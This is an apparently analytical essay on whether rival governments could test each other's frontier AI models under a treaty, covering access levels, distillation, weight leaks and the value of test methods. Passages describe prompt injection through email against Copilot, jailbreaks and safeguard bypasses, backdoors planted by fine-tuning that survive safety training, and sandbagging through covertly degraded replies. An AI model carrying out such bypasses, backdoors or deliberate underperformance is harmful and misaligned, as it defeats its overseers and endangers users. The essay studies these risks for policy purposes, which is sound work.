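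On this evidence, a government test today would probably produce a result between the 40 and the 70 in the invented treaty case. The testers would get past the model's refusals and use a decent scaffold, but there is no published evidence that a government has fine-tuned someone else's closed model, which is the step that produced the 70.

Some American work needs no special access. In October, the company Scale AI published the results of about 30 leading models on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with CAISSI. The best model answered roughly 67 per cent correctly, FedScoop reports. Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot learn them in training, but this does not prevent under-elicitation.

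### Has any government held a closed model's weights?

No developer or government has announced a handover of closed weights for testing. In the closest public case, the US government wanted to use the model.

OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes an agreement to install o1 or a similar model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Scientists from the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories, which all work on nuclear weapons, would share it. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, by then on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 for national security research. OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month, so o3 was close to the best model available but no longer the newest.

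A computer must hold a model's weights in memory to run it, so a copy of o3's weights was almost certainly inside a US government laboratory. The announcements don't say who controlled the files, or whether laboratory staff could copy or fine-tune them. A company can install a model on a customer's machine and still prevent the customer from copying or changing the weights.

So at least one government has probably had a near-frontier closed model on its premises, but none is known to have had one that its testers could freely alter. In the Los Alamos case, the company was subject to the government's own laws and could expect recourse if something leaked. The CAISI tests in classified settings may have involved similar arrangements, though Edwards doesn't say whose machines the models ran on.

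A government can download open-weight models and test them however it likes. Hurel and colleagues note that CAISI's mandate since 2025 includes assessing adversaries' AI systems for weaknesses and hidden malicious behaviour. American testers can fine-tune a Chinese model with published weights for as long as their budget lasts, without Beijing's agreement, and Chinese testers can do the same with gpt-oss. But a state that had built a very dangerous model would presumably not publish it, so this route is least likely to cover the models that matter most for a treaty.

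### The American framework

The American government tests AI models under voluntary agreements with developers. The most important recent rules come from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains the process. National security agencies build a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American signals intelligence service, decides which models cross a classified threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before the developers share them with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

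The federation objects that the same official sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which already have staff with security clearances and don't depend on AI companies for money. The secrecy of the threshold is a further problem for a treaty. The order creates something quite close to a capability trigger, but a rival can't compare the threshold with its own or tell whether an American model has crossed it.

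Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed the testing framework by its early August deadline. The framework covers only cybersecurity, not biological weapons. CBS News reported in September that the government had still not published it. Officials told companies they would review only closed models, according to a press report summarised in GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*.

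"Voluntary" needs some qualification, because a company may be free to refuse a White House request but has strong reasons not to. In June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

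CAISI, which would seem the natural tester under any agreement, is in a weak position. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director. One director lasted days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will politicise the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

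The budget matters especially for worst-case tests. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers simulated an attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing alone. CAISSI could pay for ten such tests a year if it spent nothing on salaries.

The Associated Press also reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking why since August. That changed slightly on 24 November, when the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for public comments on a CAISSI draft about measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term) is a notice about method, whereas Congress had asked about the missing reports on how particular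 systems performed.

### The European clause and the embedded evaluators

The European Union comes closest to a written standard of access. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to have them evaluated for dangerous capabilities, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 adds details for companies that sign it. Hurel and colleagues report that signatories promise independent outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including, where appropriate, access to internal parts of the model and versions without safeguards.

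Much depends on the words "sufficient" and "appropriate", which the Code does not define in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues built their scale partly to fill this gap. They match the Code's categories of best practice, the state of the art and "more innovative" methods to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, but acknowledge that others could read the Code differently. The most definite figure they find is the 20 working days, which the Code treats as adequate for most evaluations. They also infer from its rules on monitoring after release that evaluators should get the model version with the fewest safeguards and access to its chain of thought.

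If they are right, European rules already point to AL1 as a minimum, and no American rule does. But the clause covers independent evaluators and doesn't give a foreign government the right to send its own.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators, outsiders who work within the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged that month to match the commitment, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could follow a model throughout its development, whereas pre-release testers examine it for a week or a month at the end.

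Testers could also see more of what AI agents do. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent testing, told the Associated Press that testers need the whole sequence of steps, because checking only the final result can miss a serious mistake along the way. In a capability test, a record of those steps might show that a model got most of the way through a break-in before stopping, which a "fail" score alone would not show.

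Because the companies remain in charge, they can limit what the evaluators see and disregard their findings, as the Associated Press points out. The voluntary safety pact that leading AI companies signed with Trump later that month has a similar weakness, because the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies. A rival government would have little reason to rely on an evaluator whom the developer could dismiss.

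### Britain loses its place in the queue

Close allies can disagree even over access far more limited than access to the weights. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only, and AISI was not among them. According to ITPro, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. De Zoete told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model.

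Later that month, Politico reported a wider restriction. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, an unnamed senior official said that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

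That last claim is hard to check. AISI tested Astra before its release, which is consistent with a policy of American testing first only if the Americans had already finished their tests. The request itself is better supported. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Earlier in the year, the US government went further and blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

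The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US administration had reversed the request and that developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The White House did not immediately comment. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models.

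The only model he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, so his announcement is weaker evidence of a full reversal than it sounds. British ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, but The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes Narayan on weeks of talks with Washington and the developers "to retain access". NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites the Telegraph as reporting that he also lobbied for the change. Asked whether the change would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

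The dispute was about who would test first. As far as the published accounts show, Britain was not asking to fine-tune the models or hold their weights. Even so, and despite being a friendly government, it had to lobby for weeks to regain access for its testers. Chinese testers would need much deeper access to run a worst-case test, and they would be asking the same White House for it.

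## Why would a state refuse a rival access to its model?

Foreign testers measuring one dangerous capability would also learn much more about the model. Their country could use some of that information to build a better model, and some to attack systems that already use the host state's model. Deeper access would let the testers learn more, so a host might accept one kind of test and refuse another.

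Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers into seven categories. In model theft, an outsider gets a working copy of the model. In capability reconstruction, the outsider learns enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one. Model manipulation means altering the model, while a jailbreak or safety bypass gets around its safeguards without altering it. The other three are ordinary security failures: accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after permission has ended.

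This list was written for private evaluators working under contract, and it covers hostile states mainly as intruders who might exploit an evaluator's access. In a treaty test, the evaluator would be the hostile state, so the risk ratings may be too low. Google's support for the work could have pushed the ratings up, since a developer has an interest in limiting outside access.

### Learning from the answers

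Even at AL1, where testers only send prompts and read replies, they can start training an imitation of the model. They can save many replies and fine-tune another model until it gives similar ones. This is called distillation, and it works like the training on demonstrations described earlier, except that a stronger model writes the demonstrations.

Replies that include raw reasoning are especially useful, because the copy can learn the steps as well as the answer. Log-probabilities, which testers get at AL2, also help. For each word of a reply, training tries to reduce the quantity

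−Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*)

where *p*(*w*) is the probability that the original model gives to the word *w*, *q*(*w*) is the probability that the copy gives it, and the sum covers every possible word. Testers who see only text have to act as if the word that appeared had a probability of 1. If the original gave one word 60 per cent and another 40, a single reply shows only one of them, while the log-probabilities show both. The copy then learns more from each reply.

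The NSA, CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) and the FBI say in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Chinese firms have been distilling American models in bulk since at least late 2024. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The firms allegedly bought access through "transfer stations", resellers that hide where a request comes from. The agencies believe distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and makes developing a leading model much faster and cheaper.

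The agencies advise American developers to subtly alter their models' replies when they suspect distillation. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other recommended defences, including limiting how deeply the model reasons and switching suspects to a weaker model without telling them. In a treaty test, all of these would count as sandbagging, so the host would have to turn off its defences against copying for the visitors most likely to copy the model.

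### Looking inside and making changes

At AL3, testers also see the architecture (how the parts of the network fit together), the training data and the developer's methods. A rival could use these to skip expensive experiments the host has already run. This knowledge is valuable even without the weights. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage, alleging that he stole information about the hardware and software of the company's AI supercomputers.

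Access to the internals, especially gradients, also makes it easier to find inputs that get past a model's safeguards. An attack found during a test might work against the same model when a bank or ministry uses it. Hurel and colleagues describe a flaw of this general kind that researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot in 2025. An outsider could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would leak the recipient's private data when it processed the message.

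Fine-tuning also lets testers tamper with the model. They could train in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. Hurel and colleagues cite research in which planted behaviour survived later safety training. Their Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each danger. "High" means the attack would be much harder without that access, and "medium" means the access helps appreciably but isn't the main route. A dash means they gave no rating. The last column covers use of the model to do real harm, which they treat as an outcome of the other dangers.

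| What the tester gets | Theft | Capability reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Use for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium |
| Reading the internals, including weights | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | – | High | High | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
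| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Fine-tuning is rated medium for theft risk, while reading the weights is rated high. This suggests that a host could offer a fine-tuning service without exposing its model to the greatest risk of theft. Fine-tuning's high ratings for other dangers are harder to apply to a treaty test, because its row covers both a service that accepts a file of examples and direct editing of the weights, which allows much more tampering.

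A host could also give the testers a separate copy of the model on the host's own machines and delete it afterwards, so that nothing they changed would reach real users. This would remove most of the danger from backdoors, but the testers could still misuse the copy during the test. It would be a powerful model with no safeguards and extra training in breaking into networks, and the testers could slip real targets in among the practice tasks. If the host's power companies used some of the software in the test, the testers might leave with a list of that software's flaws.

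### Why nobody can recall a leaked copy

A rival that has the weights has the model itself, so it doesn't need to imitate it. It can look for weaknesses on its own computers, where the host can't see the attempts. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes and would fit on a portable drive. Copying leaves the original files in place, so the host may not notice it.

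In 2023, Meta lost control of its LLaMA model after sharing it with approved outside researchers. The full model, including its weights, appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose users pass on pieces of the files they download. Meta could still decide whom to supply, but anyone it refused could get the model elsewhere.

A treaty could require testers to delete their copy of the model, and the host's officials could watch them do it, but this would prove only that they had deleted that copy. To rule out other copies, the host would have to search every computer and storage drive its rival owned. A copy loses value as better models appear, but one that could break into a particular control system would remain dangerous until somebody fixed that system.

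*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND Corporation report, describes dozens of ways to steal a model's weights. A rival that was allowed to take the weights away for testing would not need any of these methods.

### What the score would tell a rival

Even if the testers copied nothing, they would learn the result, and a state that benefits from uncertainty about its strength would lose something whatever the score. In the invented treaty case, the rival would learn from a confirmed score of 70 that its own networks were in danger and that it should speed up its programme. A confirmed 40 might calm the rival, but could also show that the host was further behind than it had let people believe.

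Hurel and colleagues note that evaluation results reveal what a model can do and where its developer is heading. Results for individual tasks would reveal more than the total score. If the model broke into one type of industrial controller but failed against another, the rival would know which of its own controllers to replace first.

The host can't avoid this loss altogether, because the purpose of the test is to give its rival information. It could try to reveal only whether the model had crossed the trigger. The American government already keeps its threshold for hacking ability classified, so it would probably be reluctant to publish detailed scores.

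### How Washington has guarded its models

The US government has recently tried to keep foreigners from using a model even in the ordinary way, with its safeguards on. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend every foreign national's access to the company's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company says the order also covered its foreign employees. To comply, it had to switch both models off for every customer.

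Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos 5, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The article calls the US order limiting foreign access the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Earlier controls focused on the chips and tools behind AI, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

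The letter gave no specifics about the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. The company had reviewed a demonstration and found it exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It thought a narrow bypass was a poor reason to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

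The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models. Politics may have influenced the original order, because Anthropic had been in dispute with the administration over military use of its models. But if the government was worried that foreigners might get past a model's safeguards, a worst-case test would be far harder to approve, because the testers would start with the safeguards off.

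The episode also shows how much control a developer keeps while the weights stay on its own machines. Anthropic could cut off every user within about a day of receiving the letter, but it could not have stopped anyone from using a copy in Beijing.

### Beijing's reasons for caution

On 9 September, the day after the advisory came out, China's commerce ministry called the American accusations about distillation groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson describes distillation as a common and neutral technique, and says that some American companies have disclosed distilling many Chinese models. National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the ministry also objected to security agencies intervening in ordinary commerce on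 behalf of private companies. Beijing had already countered in July that American developers trained their models on Chinese examples, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*.

The state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* complains that the American agencies gave no evidence. The NSA, CISA and FBI list the models each firm allegedly copied, though their dates are imprecise. They say DeepSeek used GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The mistake doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it gives Beijing a fair reason to ask for the underlying records.

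This dispute reflects a broader suspicion in Beijing that Washington wants to stop China from catching up. China's commerce ministry accuses the United States of seeking a monopoly on computing power. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem in their AI competition. Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously, but it objects to measures that could restrict its progress.

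A test could hurt China whatever the result, if Beijing is right about American motives. A high score for hacking would give Washington an argument for new sanctions on the model's developer, while a low score would suggest that existing restrictions were working. Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the Global Times that Washington forcibly links companies' technical work to the Chinese state and military, apparently to justify further sanctions. The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities* reports that the NSA and other American agencies warned that better Chinese models could strengthen China's military and its cyberattacks. A capability test would give those agencies measurements to support their warning.

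A state would have more reasons to refuse deeper access. Training data records would show whether a company had distilled American models, and an inspection of its machines would show how many restricted American chips it had. An innocent company might welcome the chance to clear its name, but its government would still have to let American officials examine the supply of computing power that Washington is trying to limit. Those officials would probably include staff from the US government's testing centre, whose job also includes looking for weaknesses in adversaries' AI.

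China also has valuable methods to protect. Many companies prefer Chinese models to more powerful but more expensive American ones, according to The Straits Times. Capability reconstruction would expose the sort of techniques that keep those costs down. Publishing a model's weights, as Chinese developers often do, doesn't reveal how they trained it so cheaply.

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank, holds that the two countries need not share model parameters (weights). This position rules out the deepest form of access for both sides, but leaves open whether either would let the other fine-tune a model through a service. A serious compromise would probably have to begin with that kind of access.

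### Would a supervised test add to what already leaks?

One could argue that refusing access protects very little, because so much has leaked already. Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that Chinese laboratories had held 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot also trained its Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, which the US government had barred all foreigners from using in June.

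This is a good argument when the model is already on sale. A rival that can buy millions of replies through resellers would gain little more from a modest number of supervised queries, and the host would at least know what its visitors had asked.

A serious worst-case test is much larger, though. AISI found that some cybersecurity tasks need budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Running 500 tasks at that budget would use up to 5 billion tokens, which may be comparable to the "billions" that the agencies say Z.AI took from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Much of the test's total would be text the model rereads, so it would be less useful per token as training data. But the testers would also see raw reasoning from an unreleased model with its safeguards off, which no customer can buy.

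Distillation also seems to transfer only part of a model's ability. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in an April 2026 memo that distilled copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But he also warned that they "appear to match" American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, Bessent said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

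American officials have an interest in presenting the copying as serious and their country's lead as safe. But if they are even roughly right, a model's original weights are worth far more than a large collection of its replies. Hurel and colleagues say too little is known about the Google espionage case to tell whether it led to a full copy of any model. No public evidence shows that either government holds the weights of the other's best closed model, so handing them over for a test would give away something that neither distillation nor spying is known to have obtained.

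## Why are the test methods themselves secret?

The testing state also has secrets to protect, because the host could keep the examples that raised its model's score from 40 to 70 and reuse them. One way to measure the host's gain is to estimate how much extra training it would have needed to reach 70 without them.

### Measuring a method in training compute

A developer can improve a model by training a bigger version with more compute (computing power), or by adding something afterwards, such as tools, better prompts or fine-tuning. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put both on one scale. They define a method's compute-equivalent gain as the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

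1. Train a model with compute *C* and record its score, *p*₁.
2. Add the method and record the new score, *p*₂.
3. Estimate *C*′, the compute that a model of the same family would need to reach *p*₂ without the method.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

In the invented treaty case, suppose that each doubling of training compute adds 10 points. Going from 40 to 70 without the testers' method would then take three doublings, or eight times the compute. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million. A host that had spent that much on its model would have to spend about $400 million to reach 70 by training alone, and the inspectors would have shown it a much cheaper way.

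The paper's own examples use real models, including Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion weights that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine and two other tools. The fine-tuning took about 0.1 per cent of the compute used to train the original model. On questions about facts, mathematics and dates, Toolformer then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20. On another group of questions, Toolformer beat a model trained with 7 times its compute, which shows only that the gain there was more than 7.

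Most of the methods in the survey had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. These are results from models that are now long out of date:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
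| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Agent scaffold | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times higher |
| Trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

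Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and don't have high confidence in any single figure. The gains are often narrow. Extra training compute tends to improve a model at almost everything, whereas learning to use a calculator improves it mainly at arithmetic. If a host kept the inspectors' intrusion examples, its model would probably become better at breaking into networks and not much better at anything else, but that is the skill the treaty was meant to limit.

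### Newer estimates, and how long a secret lasts

The most useful recent estimate concerns reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before they answer. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025 by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, the older model on which OpenAI probably based it. Epoch fitted a curve of test scores against training compute for OpenAI's models and used it to estimate how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a set of postgraduate-level science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several tests and pairs of models, the multiple was around 10, with a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20 per cent to the compute.

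Reasoning models do better partly because they write much more before answering. Anyone with the money can let a model think for longer, so not all of this gain comes from know-how that a tester could give away. Epoch's comparison of two Claude models attributes roughly half the gain to training and half to longer thinking, while *How well does RL scale* argues that longer thinking accounts for most of it. With scaffolds too, some of what looks like the benefit of a secret method may come from a bigger budget. In the ARC-AGI-3 tests in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the scaffolds with higher average scores also cost more to run, but the paper doesn't establish whether the extra spending caused the improvement.

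The value of a secret also falls as everyone else improves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review, offers a best guess that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. If a method has a gain of *G* and this yearly factor is *r*, general progress makes up for the lack of the method in

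log *G* / log *r* years.

A method with a gain of 10 would then keep its advantage for one year at Epoch's central figure, about three years and four months at the slow end, and seven months at the fast end. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate, which would shorten the period slightly further.

I would not put much weight on the exact dates, but

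 a rival might well need longer to rediscover a narrow method for breaking into networks, since most of the field is working on other things. Epoch also warns that existing estimates don't fully capture improvements made after the main round of training, which is where most elicitation methods belong. And progress may depend on hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the individual improvements it tested had small effects, and that the largest gains came from changes that help more as training runs grow. A rival short of chips would have trouble catching up through that kind of progress.

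### What a test can give away

Know-how can reach the host through the written protocol, through the test tasks, and through the experience of the people who watch.

The written protocol includes the prompts, the scaffold's code, the training examples and any training environments, which are simulated tasks with a program that marks the result. Even a scaffold alone can substantially improve a model's performance. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for a weaker one, which was then tested on understanding what other people believe. The best scaffold raised its score by 0.423, to 0.912, without changing its weights. Stronger models benefited less from this help, so a leading state's model might gain less.

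A scaffold can also leave a lasting improvement in the model. *AutoScaffold* (2026) studies scaffolds that help a model during reinforcement learning and that researchers then remove, so the model has to solve the tasks alone. Training environments are probably more valuable than scaffolds, because a program that grades a test can also compute rewards in training. OpenAI's gpt-oss team used capture-the-flag challenges this way. Epoch's review reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions of dollars on data, including such environments.

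Much of the written protocol is public in outline. Every method in the table above came from a published paper, and OpenAI has explained which two settings raised its ARC-AGI-3 scores. But the best training data and environments mostly stay private. OpenAI's account of the gpt-oss test describes the kinds of material the team used, but not in enough detail for a reader to repeat the training.

The test tasks can contain secrets that have nothing to do with AI. A question about growing a pathogen shows the step at which the testers expect a terrorist to fail, and the marking scheme may show how to get past it. A hacking task could reveal a software flaw that the testing state's own spies use. Testers could not mark some questions about nuclear weapons without classified answers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) adds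 that a study of the danger AI poses to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. The paper also points out that a good numerical test could guide a state that wants the dangerous capability, because the scores would show whether each new version of its AI was getting closer.

Public question sets avoid these problems, but the answers may have been in the models' training data. Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials of secure testing environments that keep the questions hidden.

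Observers would learn things that no protocol contains. A protocol might specify training on 2,000 examples, but not which 20,000 the team had thrown away, or how a specialist knew that a failed run needed a different scaffold instead of more training. *AutoScaffold* describes how much of this work depends on people, who design training aids based on their understanding of the subject and the model's failures, and often revise them over repeated runs. An engineer from the host state who observed a six-month test would see many of those decisions. Very little of this experience is public, since research papers mostly describe the runs that worked.

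That could change if AI takes over the work. *AutoScaffold* examines whether a language model can design and adjust the scaffolds by itself, using the other model's training record. Specialists' know-how would then become software, which the testing state could hide more easily but could also lose all at once.

### What Washington told Moscow about nuclear locks

The United States faced a similar choice over permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. It wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet detonation could have started a war that neither government intended. Bucknall and colleagues report that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

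Their account draws on *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Ding argues that such help sometimes stops because of tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't easily write down. Soviet engineers could build a simple lock once they had the basic idea. Later American locks were far more complex and sat deep inside the warhead, where a thief could not easily bypass them. To help another country build one, American weapons specialists would have had to work closely with that country's specialists, who would have learned a good deal about American warheads. Washington turned down a Chinese request for the technology in the 1990s. After 2001 it also decided against giving the locks to Pakistan, partly for legal reasons, though it paid for other nuclear security measures there.

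Some advice about AI testing resembles the early locks. The advice to fine-tune a model before deciding it is harmless can be shared in one sentence, and a government that follows it is less likely to misjudge its own system. Teaching a rival to build a good set of intrusion exercises is more like helping with the later locks, because it requires long contact between specialists.

The comparison understates the risk of AI testing in one respect. The United States lost little if Soviet engineers copied the lock design perfectly, because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. But a good elicitation method makes a model more capable, so the testing state loses more the better the host copies it.

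### How risky is cooperation on testing?

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of rivals working together on AI safety. The work could advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help the rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do deliberate harm. They consider these risks for several kinds of cooperation, including evaluations (tests of what a model can do), research on verification (ways to confirm a claim about an AI system) and shared protocols (agreed statements of good practice).

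| Risk | Evaluations | Verification research | Shared protocols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances capabilities worldwide | Unlikely directly, but developers may chase a hard test | Unlikely for most methods, which confirm existing claims | Unlikely on established topics |
| Helps the rival more | Elicitation methods could directly improve its models | Some methods could reveal unknown properties of a model | Minimal where both sides already know the material |
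| Exposes other secrets | Depends on the subject; likely for hacking | Inspectors may see hardware and security systems | Avoidable by choosing less sensitive topics |
| Allows deliberate harm | Limited for joint question sets, greater for joint testing | A rival could hide a backdoor in the tools | No direct access to AI systems, but states may bend standards to suit themselves |

They conclude that rivals would find it less challenging to cooperate on verification research and shared protocols than on evaluations, though they don't say that rivals should avoid evaluations. The paper looks mainly at risks and leaves the benefits of each area for later work, so it can't show which kind of cooperation is most worthwhile. Its authors all list Western institutions, and the Chinese government might consider different things sensitive.

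A treaty with a capability trigger would need evaluation, the harder kind of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues use "evaluation" for uncovering new information about a model, and "verification" for confirming something that a state has already claimed, such as how much compute it used in a training run. Even if a host claims that its model can't score above 60, nobody can confirm that without seriously trying to get a higher score.

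### The case for sharing, and where to stop

The best argument for sharing test methods is the one that applied to the nuclear locks. A government with weak testers may deploy a model believing it scores 40, and discover only when something goes wrong that it can score 70. If that model could damage networks in other countries, rivals would be safer with the government knowing the higher score before deploying it.

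Sharing test methods would also help explain disagreements. If one government scores a model at 40 and the other scores it at 70, they need to know whether they tested it differently or whether one of them is lying. Some methods won't stay secret anyway. Davidson and colleagues note that improvements of this kind are often cheap, so a much wider range of people can discover them than can afford to train a leading model.

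The argument assumes that a high score will make the rival cautious. A military that learns how to get a score of 70 from its model might instead decide to use it. A leading state may also worry that sharing its methods would reveal how capable its own unreleased models are.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which means taking precautions before a model reaches the level testers consider dangerous, in case later methods bring out more capability. A treaty could use the same idea to keep current methods secret. If public methods tend to fall 30 points short of the best private ones, the two governments could test with public methods and lower the trigger score from 60 to 30. But the size of the buffer would give the rival a good idea of how far ahead the private methods were. The lower trigger would also forbid some models that could not score above 60 with any method.

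Instead of sharing everything or nothing, the testing state could disclose its know-how by degrees:

| What the testing state discloses | What the host learns | Likely cost to the testing state |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and marking rules, such as how to count cheating | How to compare the two governments' results | Very low |
| Public testing software and published methods | Almost nothing new | Very low |
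| Ways to make tests of harmless skills more reliable | How to run better tests | Low |
| Numbers of attempts, token budgets and staff | How hard a serious team tries | Low to moderate |
| Results from recovering a harmless hidden skill | How good the team is, but not how it works | Moderate |
| Current scaffolds, training data and environments for a dangerous skill | How to make its own models more capable | High |
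| Classified tasks and marking schemes | Weapons knowledge, software flaws and the testing state's fears | Very high |

The entries that are less risky to share mostly follow Bucknall and colleagues' judgements, and the rest extend the same reasoning. Sharing software is already normal among friendlier governments. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run a trial using Inspect, a testing framework from Britain's AISI, and Moonshot, a similar one from Singapore. Neither framework contains secret methods, although a team could use either to run them.

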